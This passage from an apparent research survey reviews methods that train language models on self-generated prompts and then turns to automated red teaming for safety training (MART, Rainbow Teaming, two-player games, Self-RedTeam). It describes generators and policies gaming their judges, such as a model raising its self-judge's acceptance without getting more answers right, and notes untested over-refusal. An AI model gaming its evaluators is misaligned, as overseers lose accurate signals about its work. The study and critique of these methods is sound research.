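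### Language Self-Play: one model in both roles

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a single model as both prompt generator and policy. A special instruction tells it to write a request, and without that instruction it simply answers. Each step of training has four parts:

1. The model writes a batch of requests.
2. It answers each request several times, and a reward model scores every answer.
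3. Each answer earns the policy its score R, and training compares this with V, the average score for that request.
4. Each request earns the generator −V, so it gains by writing requests that the policy answers badly.

One update then adjusts the shared weights for both roles, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty also discourages the generator from writing meaningless strings.

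This generator has the same objective as the reward-minimizing teacher in the maze experiments, and its prompts drifted toward impossible requests. After 500 iterations, one sample was a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000, another was a request to design a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using only a 12-liter scuba tank. The policy's response described this as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still gave a design. It put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

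In some runs the game degenerated. With one reward model, the policy learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the starting model assign a quality score, Q, of up to seven points, with two for a clear request and five for a good response. The policy's reward became R + Q, and the generator's became −V plus the average of Q. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

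Oddly, the new generator reward is highest when the two scores disagree, with a low score from the reward model (V) and a high one from the starting model (Q). If an answer is bad and both scores reflect that, the low V raises the reward but the low Q reduces it. Some requests with a low V and a high Q will be clear ones that the policy answers badly, but on others one of the two scores is wrong.

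Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct this way and compared it with the same model trained by GRPO on the Alpaca dataset. Alpaca's prompts are also synthetic, since an OpenAI model generated them from 175 human-written examples. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, counting ties separately, so an unchanged model would win about a third of the time. Training on Alpaca gave a win rate of 40.9%, and self-play gave 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it. With 805 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the three methods were indistinguishable.

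Self-play after the Alpaca training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, or about 18 more wins. Most of the gain came from one part of the benchmark, Vicuna, where wins rose from 23 to 37 out of 80. Results got worse on Koala, which consists of queries like those that chatbot users send. Kuba and colleagues think the cause was the structured, orderly style of the generated prompts. If so, prompt drift measurably hurt performance. They didn't report a run with longer Alpaca training, so some of the overall gain could come from extra training.

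### G-Zero: rewarding hints that change the answer

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge from training. Their generator writes a request together with a short hint about how to answer it. One request was for an email asking a non-profit to fund school art programs, and the hint was to open with an anecdote or statistic and present the money as an investment. The policy answers without the hint, and the system measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is added:

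δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request and hint)].

A δ of 0.05, typical of the training data, means each token becomes about 5% less likely on average. The generator's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and for requests that resemble others in the batch. The policy then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer to the original.

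δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, whether or not the change is an improvement. A hint to write like a pirate would probably produce a large δ, and the policy would then learn to prefer pirate talk. The generator is instructed to write helpful hints, but its reward doesn't depend on whether they help.

An ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base suggests that this matters. The model's average over seven scores was 33.95 before training. Training on the pairs in the lower half of the δ range raised it to 34.96, and training on all the pairs raised it to 34.65. Training on the upper half, for which the generator receives the highest rewards, raised it only to 34.04. Huang, Liu and colleagues suspect that hints with a high δ often reveal the answer, so they train only on the lower half and discard the pairs that the generator is learning to produce.

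After two rounds, the average had risen from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores in the average come from a single instruction-following test. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test, Qwen fell from 8.94 to 8.47 and Llama rose from 24.12 to 27.86. Each figure comes from one training run. The only other method in the comparison was R-Zero, which is a weak baseline for chat because it generates problems with checkable answers and treats the policy's majority answer as correct. It averaged 32.59 with Qwen and 40.89 with Llama, below each model's average before training. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on human prompts.

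Huang, Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the method. The guarantee relates prompt drift to the amount of data needed. If no kind of request is more than C times as common in real use as in the generated data, the number of pairs needed to reach a given quality grows in proportion to C. For example, if tax questions are 50 times rarer in training than in use, the bound is about 50 times as much data as with no mismatch. If the generator never writes tax questions, there is no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the hinted answer is usually the better one.

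### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces the judge and trains it alongside the generator and the policy. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the generator's reward is 1 minus the average score, minus a penalty for repetition. A data gate keeps the requests whose scores vary most, much as eva favours wide reward spreads. The policy trains on these requests with GRPO, using the judge's scores as rewards.

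The judge starts as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on preference data. J-Zero therefore uses no human prompts, but it does inherit preferences from outside. To update the judge, Chu and colleagues use two kinds of pairs whose labels come from how the answers were produced:

- The policy's answer beats the generator's answer to the same request, because only the policy has trained to answer well.
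- An answer assembled from solved subtasks beats one that the policy wrote in a single attempt.

The table shows averages over three open-ended benchmarks, scored by other language models.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.58 | 13.23 |
| G-Zero | 10.89 | 15.31 |
| R-Zero | 12.66 | 15.54 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 16.37 | not given |
| J-Zero | 20.81 | 23.41 |

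The strongest baseline keeps the judge fixed, and it accounts for 6.8 of the 11.2 points the smaller model gained. Training the judge added the other 4.4. R-Zero and G-Zero don't train against a reward model, so much of J-Zero's lead over them may come from the preferences already in its judge. When Chu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 19.58 with the judge fixed and 22.33 with it trained. Training the judge helped both times, but the smaller fixed judge outperformed the larger one by 3.2 points, so it is hard to conclude much from differences of this size.

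The large gains also came from base models, which have had no training in following instructions. These models can improve a lot just by learning to answer like an assistant, and ordinary prompts might teach that equally well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had that training, improved only from 16.97 to 17.32. No run used human prompts or an untrained generator for comparison, so we can't tell how much the targeting contributed.

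Chu and colleagues checked the judge's training labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Its choices matched 87.9% of the labels on the first kind of pair in the first round, but about 66% later. On the subtask pairs, they matched 21.1% at first and between 70% and 80% later. Training used the two kinds equally, so by this measure only about 55% of the first-round labels were right, barely better than chance. The judge still improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, where its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style.

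### Rubrics based on documents

A judge can also gain an advantage by seeing information that the policy can't. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, gave the same model every role. Their system, POP, works in four steps:

1. The model reads a document, such as a medical article, and writes a question and a reference answer.
2. It answers the question up to 32 times without the document.
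3. It reads the document again and writes a rubric with up to five weighted criteria.
4. It scores each answer on every criterion from 0 to 2. The answers with the highest and lowest weighted averages form a preference pair for DPO.

POP's generator has no reward, so it does not target the model's weaknesses. But the system does drop questions whose answers all score the same, and pairs that differ by more than 100 words in length.

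POP raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 26.7 to 29.6 on a set of health questions and from 12.3 to 16.2 on Arena-Hard. The instruction-tuned version improved from 40.4 to 41.1 on the health questions and from 50.1 to 53.8 on Arena-Hard. For the untuned model, the strongest baseline on both tests was further training on the documents, which scored 27.5 on the health questions and 14.0 on Arena-Hard. Training on the reference answers did slightly better than POP on a test of following instructions (37.5 against 36.7). POP got modest gains on open-ended requests without measuring the policy's weaknesses.

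*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) combined document-based rubrics with a targeted generator. The generator's reward for difficulty is 1 − |2g − 1|, where g is the policy's average rubric score on a task, from 0 to 1. This reward is highest when the policy meets half the criteria and zero when it meets all or none. A frozen copy of the starting model writes the rubrics and scores the answers. The policy can search for documents before it answers.

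This study has the best comparison with collected prompts. Kwan and colleagues trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts, using the same judge for scoring. The table gives averages over eight open-ended benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

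Training on generated prompts worked about as well overall as training on curated ones. All three models scored higher on creative writing with generated prompts, by 2.0 to 7.4 points. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, all three scored higher with curated prompts, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The curated prompts also came with rubrics from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. There is also some evidence that targeting the model's current weaknesses helps, because improvement stopped after the first round when Kwan and colleagues kept the generator fixed.

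### When the judge is wrong

If the generator's reward depends on a judge's scores, a mistake by the judge can raise the reward just as a failure by the policy does. Suppose the judge's score equals the true quality plus an error. J-Zero's generator then earns 1 − quality − error, before the repetition penalty. To use an invented number, if the judge scores good answers to a request 0.6 too low, the generator earns as much extra reward as it would if the answers really were 0.6 worse.

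| Request | True quality | Judge's score | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain vaccines to a ten-year-old | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Write a two-line condolence note | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Summarize research on school uniforms, with sources | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Here the judge underrates short answers and gives high scores to answers with invented sources. The generator therefore gets the most reward for requesting condolence notes, which the policy already writes well, and the least for requests that lead the policy to invent sources, which is its worst failure. J-Zero's data gate wouldn't necessarily help, because a bias toward longer notes would widen the variation in scores. The same problem arises with eva.

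Generators do exploit weaknesses like these. In SCOPE, the judge also checks that each task relates to its source document. Without these checks, the generator turned to generic tasks unrelated to the documents. G-Zero has no judge, but it had a similar problem. In an exploratory third round, every candidate pair failed the quality filters, which Huang, Liu and colleagues partly blame on odd hints that raised δ without giving useful guidance.

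The policy also exploits judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy against a hidden answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. Using several judges didn't solve this, since three models from different families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

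The questions in that experiment were fixed, so it doesn't show what a prompt generator would do. But Zhou also points out that the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the policy's error rate. The gap was 0.74 in the main experiment, where Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. It was 0.09 when the model could reason and started with 84% accuracy. A generator that looks for hard requests raises the policy's error rate by design, so it probably moves training toward the conditions in which a judge is easiest to fool.

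The most effective fix was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. An open-ended request, such as one for a condolence note, has no single right answer, but a judge could write its rubric before it sees any responses. SCOPE does this, whereas POP shows the rubric writer a sample of the responses first. Rubrics do seem to help. In a test with 150 examples of bias toward length, formatting or tone, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that they made every model tested more robust.

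Evaluations of these systems barely use human preferences. Language models scored the open-ended results for Language Self-Play, G-Zero, J-Zero and SCOPE, and none of the four papers reports a check by human raters. POP comes closest to such a check. Huang, Chou and colleagues took 4,096 requests from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by human experts, and had their model write its own rubrics and score its own answers. A stronger model then scored the same answers using the experts' rubrics. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.27, but they agreed on which answer in the chosen preference pair was better, or tied, 79% of the time.

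That is decent accuracy for preference labels, but the requests came from HealthBench, not from POP's generator. A generator that received higher rewards for requests the judge got wrong would probably lower this accuracy.

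## Training experiments: writing new prompts from observed failures

Other experiments collect the policy's failures and write new prompts from them. This is more direct than eva, whose rewriter is never given those failures. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where an answer key shows which problems the policy failed. In these experiments, a policy that can't solve a problem probably can't supply the answers to new problems like it. The eva method mostly avoids this difficulty by choosing prompts with at least one comparatively good response.

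### SwS: new problems from failed ones

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, identified weaknesses by watching the policy train. They ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on an ordinary problem set, with eight attempts per problem, and recorded the accuracy on each problem every time it came up. A problem counts as a weakness if its accuracy never reaches 50% and the trend is downward. Here is the rule applied to four invented problems:

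| Correct answers out of eight, over four passes | Trend | Weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | Falling | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | Rising | No |
| 7, 6, 6, 5 | Falling | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Flat | No |

As written, the formula in the last row excludes any problem that the policy has never solved, although Liang and colleagues describe it as covering consistent failures. Their code may use a less strict condition than the formula.

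They start with a training run because an untrained base model fails many problems that it masters after a little reinforcement learning. The remaining steps turn the failures into new problems:

1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lists the concepts behind each failed problem, such as the properties of equilateral triangles.
2. SwS combines concepts from the same category, favouring those that often occur together or have similar meanings. The Llama model writes a problem from each combination.
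3. SwS removes multiple-choice, multi-part and proof questions. Two models rate the rest, and SwS discards the poorly rated ones (78% in the largest experiment).
4. A model trained for reasoning answers each problem several times. Its most common answer becomes the key, unless fewer than half of its answers agree, in which case SwS drops the problem.
5. The policy attempts each problem, and SwS keeps those with a pass rate between 25% and 75%.
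6. The policy trains for another 600 steps on the original problems plus about 40,000 new ones.

SwS counted 1,905 of the 17,545 original problems as weaknesses for the 32-billion-parameter model. It started with a budget of one million new problems and used 40,000 of them.

Each category's share of the budget is its failure rate divided by the sum of all categories' failure rates. If four categories have failure rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, they get 20,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 5,000 of the 40,000 problems. The size of a category doesn't matter, so a rare topic gets as many new problems as a common one with the same failure rate. This would give a chatbot's training data the wrong mix of topics.

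The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The baseline was trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. Two of the benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school competition, with 30 problems in each set. The reported averages use only one run on each AIME set, so the last column shows the gain recalculated with Liang and colleagues' averages over 32 runs.

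| Qwen2.5 model | Original problems only | SwS | Reported gain | Gain with 32 AIME runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Over half of the largest model's reported gain came from one run on AIME 2025, where the baseline solved 2 problems and the SwS model solved 12. The gains are still substantial after the correction. The 7B model also solved more of the training problems it had consistently failed, including another 20% of those in intermediate algebra. It did so even though it was trained on each original problem about a quarter as often as the baseline.

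However, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of targeting. The SwS model had 40,000 new problems of suitable difficulty, with answers from another model, while the baseline kept repeating an old set. Liang and colleagues didn't compare SwS with problems written the same way from randomly chosen concepts.

The closest experiment to that control used existing problems from Big-Math, a large collection. It compared training on 40,000 problems similar to the policy's failures with training on 40,000 chosen at random. The similar problems produced higher accuracy, and the policy mastered the random ones quickly. This is decent evidence for using failures to choose problems, but problems that resemble failures are also harder on average, so a random set of equal difficulty might have done as well.

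*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compared several ways to choose the examples from which a model writes new ones. Choosing examples with a high training loss worked best overall, though choosing ones the model had answered wrongly often used data more efficiently.

### ReverseGen: rewarding the generator for failures

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, trained the prompt generator itself. Their method, ReverseGen, first teaches a small model to imitate example prompts for a task. This generator writes new prompts, the target model answers them, and a checker marks each answer as a success or a failure. DPO then trains the generator to prefer prompts that made the target fail over prompts that didn't. After up to three rounds, the target trains on the generated prompts paired with good answers.

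The study has a useful control, a generator that has learned to imitate the examples but has had no training on failures.

| Experiment | Before | Untargeted prompts | Targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 3B generator (lower is better) | 10.94% | 2.19% | 0.84% |
| Unsafe answers, 7B generator (lower is better) | 10.94% | 2.17% | 0.66% |
| Honesty score, 2,448 prompts | not given | 0.685 | 0.703 |
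| Honesty score, 10,000 prompts | not given | 0.729 | 0.763 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.89% | 81.44% | 80.93% |
| GSM-Plus (harder variants of GSM8K) | 58.78% | 59.00% | 59.31% |

In the safety experiment, failure training raised the 3B generator's success rate from 6.7% to 56.7% at provoking unsafe answers from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. But when Vicuna was trained on the prompts, untargeted ones gave about 87% of the improvement that targeted ones did. On a test resembling the example prompts, Vicuna gave unsafe answers 1.41% of the time after untargeted training and 2.16% after targeted training. Targeting helped on the two tests that were less like the examples. All three tests counted only unsafe answers, so they didn't measure whether Vicuna also began refusing harmless requests.

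The prompts can also become repetitive. The 7B generator reached a success rate of only 8.5% against Llama-2-7b-chat, which was harder to make fail, and its score for novelty relative to earlier prompts fell from 35.4 to 2.4.

The honesty experiment trained Vicuna to add "I am unsure" to answers it was likely to get wrong. The score is higher when the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. Targeting helped at both data sizes, and using about four times as many prompts helped slightly more. Training on human-written questions, equal in number to the smaller set, gave a score of 0.701, almost the same as with the targeted prompts, and higher accuracy (48.2% against 44.9%).

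Some of the questions that made Vicuna uncertain were bad. One asked for f(g(x)), where f and g are both cubic, so the right answer has degree nine, but all four specific options were cubic. Li and colleagues had added a "None" option to cover such cases, but rewarding a generator for causing uncertainty still encourages it to write more of these questions.

The mathematics results show no clear benefit from targeting. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of one GSM8K score is about 1.1 points, more than twice the difference between the two methods. The control was also partly targeted, because Li and colleagues started both generators from questions the target model had failed.

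### From one failed prompt to a type of failure

A failed prompt doesn't show why the policy failed. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the policy failed a problem about triangles and planes in three dimensions. SwS used that problem's concepts to produce a question about the surface areas of two cones, which the policy always solved, and one about tangents to a circle, which it solved half the time. The new questions cover related topics, but nothing indicates that they test whatever caused the original failure.

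In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases (single inputs that the model gets wrong) from failure modes (groups of failures with the same underlying error). A mode can include failures from different topics, such as geometry and budgeting, and two geometry failures may belong to different modes.

Their system, ProbeLLM, searches for failures in two ways. It either writes questions on new topics or makes small changes to a question it has already tried. To decide which branch of the search to continue, it adds an exploration bonus to each branch's failure rate:

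score = failure rate + β√(log N / n),

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.5 and N = 12, a branch with 6 failures in 10 visits scores 0.85 and a branch with 1 failure in 2 visits scores 1.06. ProbeLLM would therefore try the less explored branch.

To find failure modes, the method groups failures by both the question and a description of the error, since grouping by question alone would mostly sort them by topic. A language model then describes each group from its most typical failures and from failures at its edge, each paired with a similar question that the target model answered correctly. These pairs help show where the weakness stops.

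Many failures don't fit a mode. The grouping algorithm left 32% to 51% of cases unassigned for the five target models that Huang, Jiang and colleagues report. Some failures are also false, because the reference answer is wrong. Human raters judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so up to 6.4% of the questions could produce false failures. These would make up about 7% of the failures of a model that gets 86% of the questions wrong, but 18% for a model that gets 36% wrong.

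Huang, Jiang and colleagues also trained two models on a mixture of discovered failures and questions the models had answered correctly. Accuracy on difficult questions found by ProbeLLM rose until the training set had 150 to 200 examples, then rose more slowly and declined slightly. Results on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that larger sets concentrated too heavily on a few kinds of error. They did not run the experiment with untargeted questions.

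Such tests are informative only if the evaluation questions aren't variants of the training questions. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for reading text in images, splits the data by source document before any error analysis, so no document in the validation set can contribute to the generated examples.

Other systems identify the missing skill before writing new prompts. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses DINA, a statistical model from educational testing. If a policy fails a problem that requires both percentages and unit conversion but solves other percentage problems, DINA attributes the failure more to unit conversion, and the generator writes problems about that. In *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains customer-service agents, one model looks for recurring errors in the agent's attempts, and another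 turns them into tasks that a program can run and check. Training on these tasks gave better results than training on general tasks, but the method can only target errors that the agent makes during training, so it may miss rare ones.

### Three ways to change a failed prompt

A question from Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows why the cause of a failure matters. In a class of 25 students, 14 have taken physics, 12 have taken chemistry and 5 have taken neither, and the model must find how many have taken both. Since 20 students have taken at least one subject, the answer is 14 + 12 − 20 = 6. The target model instead subtracted the 5 students who took neither subject as if they had taken both, which gave 14 + 12 − 5 = 21, and then calculated 25 − 21 = 4.

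Here are three possible changes to the question:

| New prompt | Right answer | Answer from the faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| Of 40 wedding guests, 22 ate fish, 19 ate lamb and 6 ate neither. How many ate both? | 7 | 5 |
| Of 25 students, 14 have studied physics, 12 chemistry and 6 both. How many have studied neither? | 5 | 5 |
| Of 25 students, 14 have studied physics and 12 chemistry. How many have studied both? | Anything from 1 to 12 | No third number to subtract |

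The wedding question keeps the cause of failure, although almost all of its words are new. The next question looks much more like the original but loses that cause, because the faulty method happens to give the right answer, so training on it could reinforce the mistake. A generator that measures similarity by wording or topic would probably choose this question over the wedding question.

The last question is unanswerable because it doesn't give the number of students who took neither subject. A model that assumes everyone took at least one will answer 1. If the answering model makes this assumption every time, all its answers will match, and the question will pass a majority vote with a false answer key. The policy would then be rewarded for making the same unsupported assumption.

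SwS's filters are meant to catch such problems, but people can easily miss them, as one of Liang and colleagues' own examples shows. They label a geometry problem "hard" because the policy matched its answer key 6.25% of the time, but the problem is impossible. It describes a line from a triangle's incenter, the centre of its inscribed circle, as tangent to that circle, and no line through a circle's centre can be tangent to it. The 25% minimum pass rate would have excluded this problem from the main experiments.

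Changed prompts that the policy answers correctly can still be useful. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a system that improves a model's instructions, not its weights. The system writes four kinds of variation on each type of failure. One kind tests whether a correction carries over to new cases, another marks cases where it shouldn't apply, a third isolates the condition that changes the right behaviour, and a fourth adds distractions. For the class question, a correction such as "always subtract the students who took neither subject from the total first" would need to be tested on questions that don't give that number.

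### APT: retrieving similar prompts

A developer can also look for existing prompts similar to those the model failed on. *APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this when building preference pairs. The model answers its training questions, and a separate assessment model compares each answer with the reference answer. If an answer scores poorly, the reference becomes the preferred response and the model's answer the rejected one. APT then retrieves an equal number of similar examples from a large pool of instructions and builds pairs from those too. It doesn't write new prompts, so its results are about using failures rather than generating prompts.

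The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in three areas. The two middle rows come from a single round of training, and all the other rows except the first come from the full iterative process.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| Failed cases only, one round | 36.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Failed and similar cases, one round | 38.1 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
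| All the model's answers as rejected responses, no selection or retrieval | 35.9 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Full APT | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that generating negative responses without selecting failures or retrieving similar cases doesn't significantly improve performance. Their results are somewhat better than this conclusion suggests, with gains of 1.8, 1.8 and 4.4 points over the starting model. Adding both selection and retrieval raised scores by another 3.3, 1.6 and 1.5 points.

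Retrieval may have helped partly by doubling the number of training examples, but no run added random examples to test this. Retrieving two or three times as many similar cases lowered all three scores. For instruction following, two cruder ways of measuring similarity gave worse results than using the failed cases alone.

### Who supplies the right answer?

Every prompt in APT comes with a reference answer, so APT doesn't have to solve the problems its policy failed. Newly written prompts have no reference answers, so ReverseGen used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer its mathematics and knowledge questions. For safety, Vicuna wrote its own answers after an added instruction to respond safely. This worked because Vicuna could already write safe answers but hadn't done so without the instruction.

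SwS gets its answer keys from a separate reasoning model and then checks them against the policy's answers. The 25% minimum requires the policy to reach the same answer as the key at least twice in eight attempts. So SwS starts with problems the policy fails, but trains it on related problems that it can already solve some of the time. This limits how difficult the new problems can be, but it also removes many bad answer keys, since two models are unlikely to make the same random mistake repeatedly.

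Liang and colleagues tested these filters with what they call a weak teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On 500 problems with known answers, the teacher's most common answer was right 85.4% of the time. They then kept only the problems where at least half of the teacher's answers agreed and the policy gave that same answer at least a quarter of the time. This left 407 problems, 97.5% of them with correct answers, so the filters removed about 63 wrong answers and 30 right ones. A policy trained on new problems labelled this way improved in every category tested.

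This result is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can learn from a weaker teacher, because the teacher scored higher than the policy in six of the seven mathematics categories and was clearly worse only in geometry and on AIME.

When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote, checked and answered the problems itself, the average gain was only 1.2 points, or 0.4 with the 32-run AIME scores. The model rated its own problems more generously than the usual raters had rated theirs, and it answered nearly half of them correctly every time. Liang and colleagues think it may also have rejected or mislabelled the hardest ones.

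Grading has a similar limitation. When Rao and colleagues replaced their assessment model with the policy itself, the final mathematics score dropped from 39.2 to 34.8, and the instruction-following score dropped from 25.0 to 18.7, slightly below its starting score. The policy judged its own mistakes poorly even though it was given the reference answers.

The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to ask for answers. Tools can partly replace one, and ProbeLLM uses web searches and Python programs to construct and check its answers. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another option for one kind of failure. Suppose a prompt asks for two bullet points and the policy writes three good ones. The response would have been correct if the prompt had asked for three, so the method writes that second prompt and uses the failed response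 as the preferred answer to it. The method still uses a stronger model for the original prompt, where that model gives a hint and the policy writes the correction.

From 2,000 starting prompts, this produced 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. Training on both raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 87.2 to 90.3. Training on the ordinary pairs alone raised it to 87.4. A separate check with three random seeds gave a smaller advantage, 88.8 against 87.8. Human raters agreed with the intended preference for 99% of 200 held-out reversed examples.

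The new prompts have to match what the response achieved. In another test, models ranked pairs of responses to reversed prompts they hadn't seen. The model trained with the reversed pairs ranked 62.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 6.8% for the model trained with ordinary pairs. Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs left accuracy at 6.8%, and adding 282 prompts made by mechanically changing the original constraints raised it only to 32.9%.

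Training only on the ordinary pairs also increased the average response length on another instruction-following test from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, compared with 2,565 when training included the reversed pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was writing more to cover every possible constraint.

The reversed pairs exclude factual, mathematical and logical errors. Rewriting the prompt can make a response with the wrong number of bullet points correct, but it can't fix a wrong tax calculation.

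## Training experiments: adversarial prompts for safety training

In safety training, the policy can nearly always give a safe response, either by refusing or by offering harmless information on the same subject. When it fails a mathematics problem, by contrast, someone has to supply the right answer before it can learn from the problem. But refusing everything is also a perfect defence against harmful prompts, so a generator that writes only harmful prompts can make the policy useless by teaching it to refuse everything.

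### From finding failures to training on them

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model respond unsafely so that its developers can correct it. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to detect offensive replies. Half a million untargeted questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. A generator trained by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, also trained the target model to respond safely, hoping to rely less on the human red teams that companies used (more than 350 people for Meta's Llama 2-Chat). In each round, they trained the generator on successful prompts and the target model on responses that reward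 models scored as both safe and helpful. To avoid repetitive prompts, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with one cell for each combination of harm type and prompt style. A new prompt can replace only the prompt already in its cell, so one successful pattern can't fill the grid. They report that fine-tuning on the resulting prompts made models safer without reducing their general ability.

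MART's measured safety improvement depends on the evaluator. After four rounds, the share of unsafe responses to a set of harmful prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8% as scored by the safety reward model, which had also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness scores dropped by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of the generator's prompts still drew unsafe responses, which left too little data for another round.

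### A two-player game with a reward for variety

A generator rewarded only for success will repeat itself, because always writing its best prompt maximizes its average success. Suppose the policy's average safety scores on three prompts are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45. A generator that minimizes the average score should write only the first, although the others work almost as well. One remedy is to add a bonus of γ times the entropy of the generator's distribution, where entropy measures how evenly the generator spreads its choices. The best probabilities are then proportional to exp(−score/γ), which gives 49%, 33% and 18% when γ = 0.05.

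Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, analysed a bonus of this kind and used a related one in their experiments. Their generator μ and policy π are separate models that train in turn on the objective

max over π of min over μ of E[r(x, y) − R_div(x)].

Here r is a classifier's estimate of the probability that response y to prompt x is safe. R_div is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning.

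Minimizing the policy's reward is also the objective that led maze-building teachers to create impossible levels, which minimax regret was meant to prevent. The objective does less harm in safety training. If every prompt has a safe response that would score 1, regret is 1 minus the reward, so the prompt with the lowest reward also has the highest regret. Zheng and colleagues hope to extend the method to helpfulness and mathematics, where that equivalence would no longer hold.

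The table shows how often each model responded unsafely to four sets of harmful prompts. The last set consists of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Training | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
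| Game without the variety reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| Game with the variety reward | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

Adapting the prompts to the policy lowered the rates by only 0.5 to 2.2 points compared with fixed prompts. Rewarding variety lowered them by another 4.4 to 7.5 points. Variety may matter more than adaptation, but no run used varied prompts from a generator that didn't adapt. The tests contained no harmless prompts, so they couldn't show whether the policy had started refusing too much.

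Zheng and colleagues prove that the game approaches a Nash equilibrium. The total that the players could still gain by changing strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas the experiments used the final models. It also assumes that both players start from uniform distributions and solve each round's optimization exactly.

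### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

When the two sides train in turn, each one practises against an opponent that stays still. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, update both at once by having a single model act as generator and policy. Their method, Self-RedTeam, has five steps:

1. As generator, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. Harmful requests should become harder to recognize, and harmless ones should start to look suspicious.
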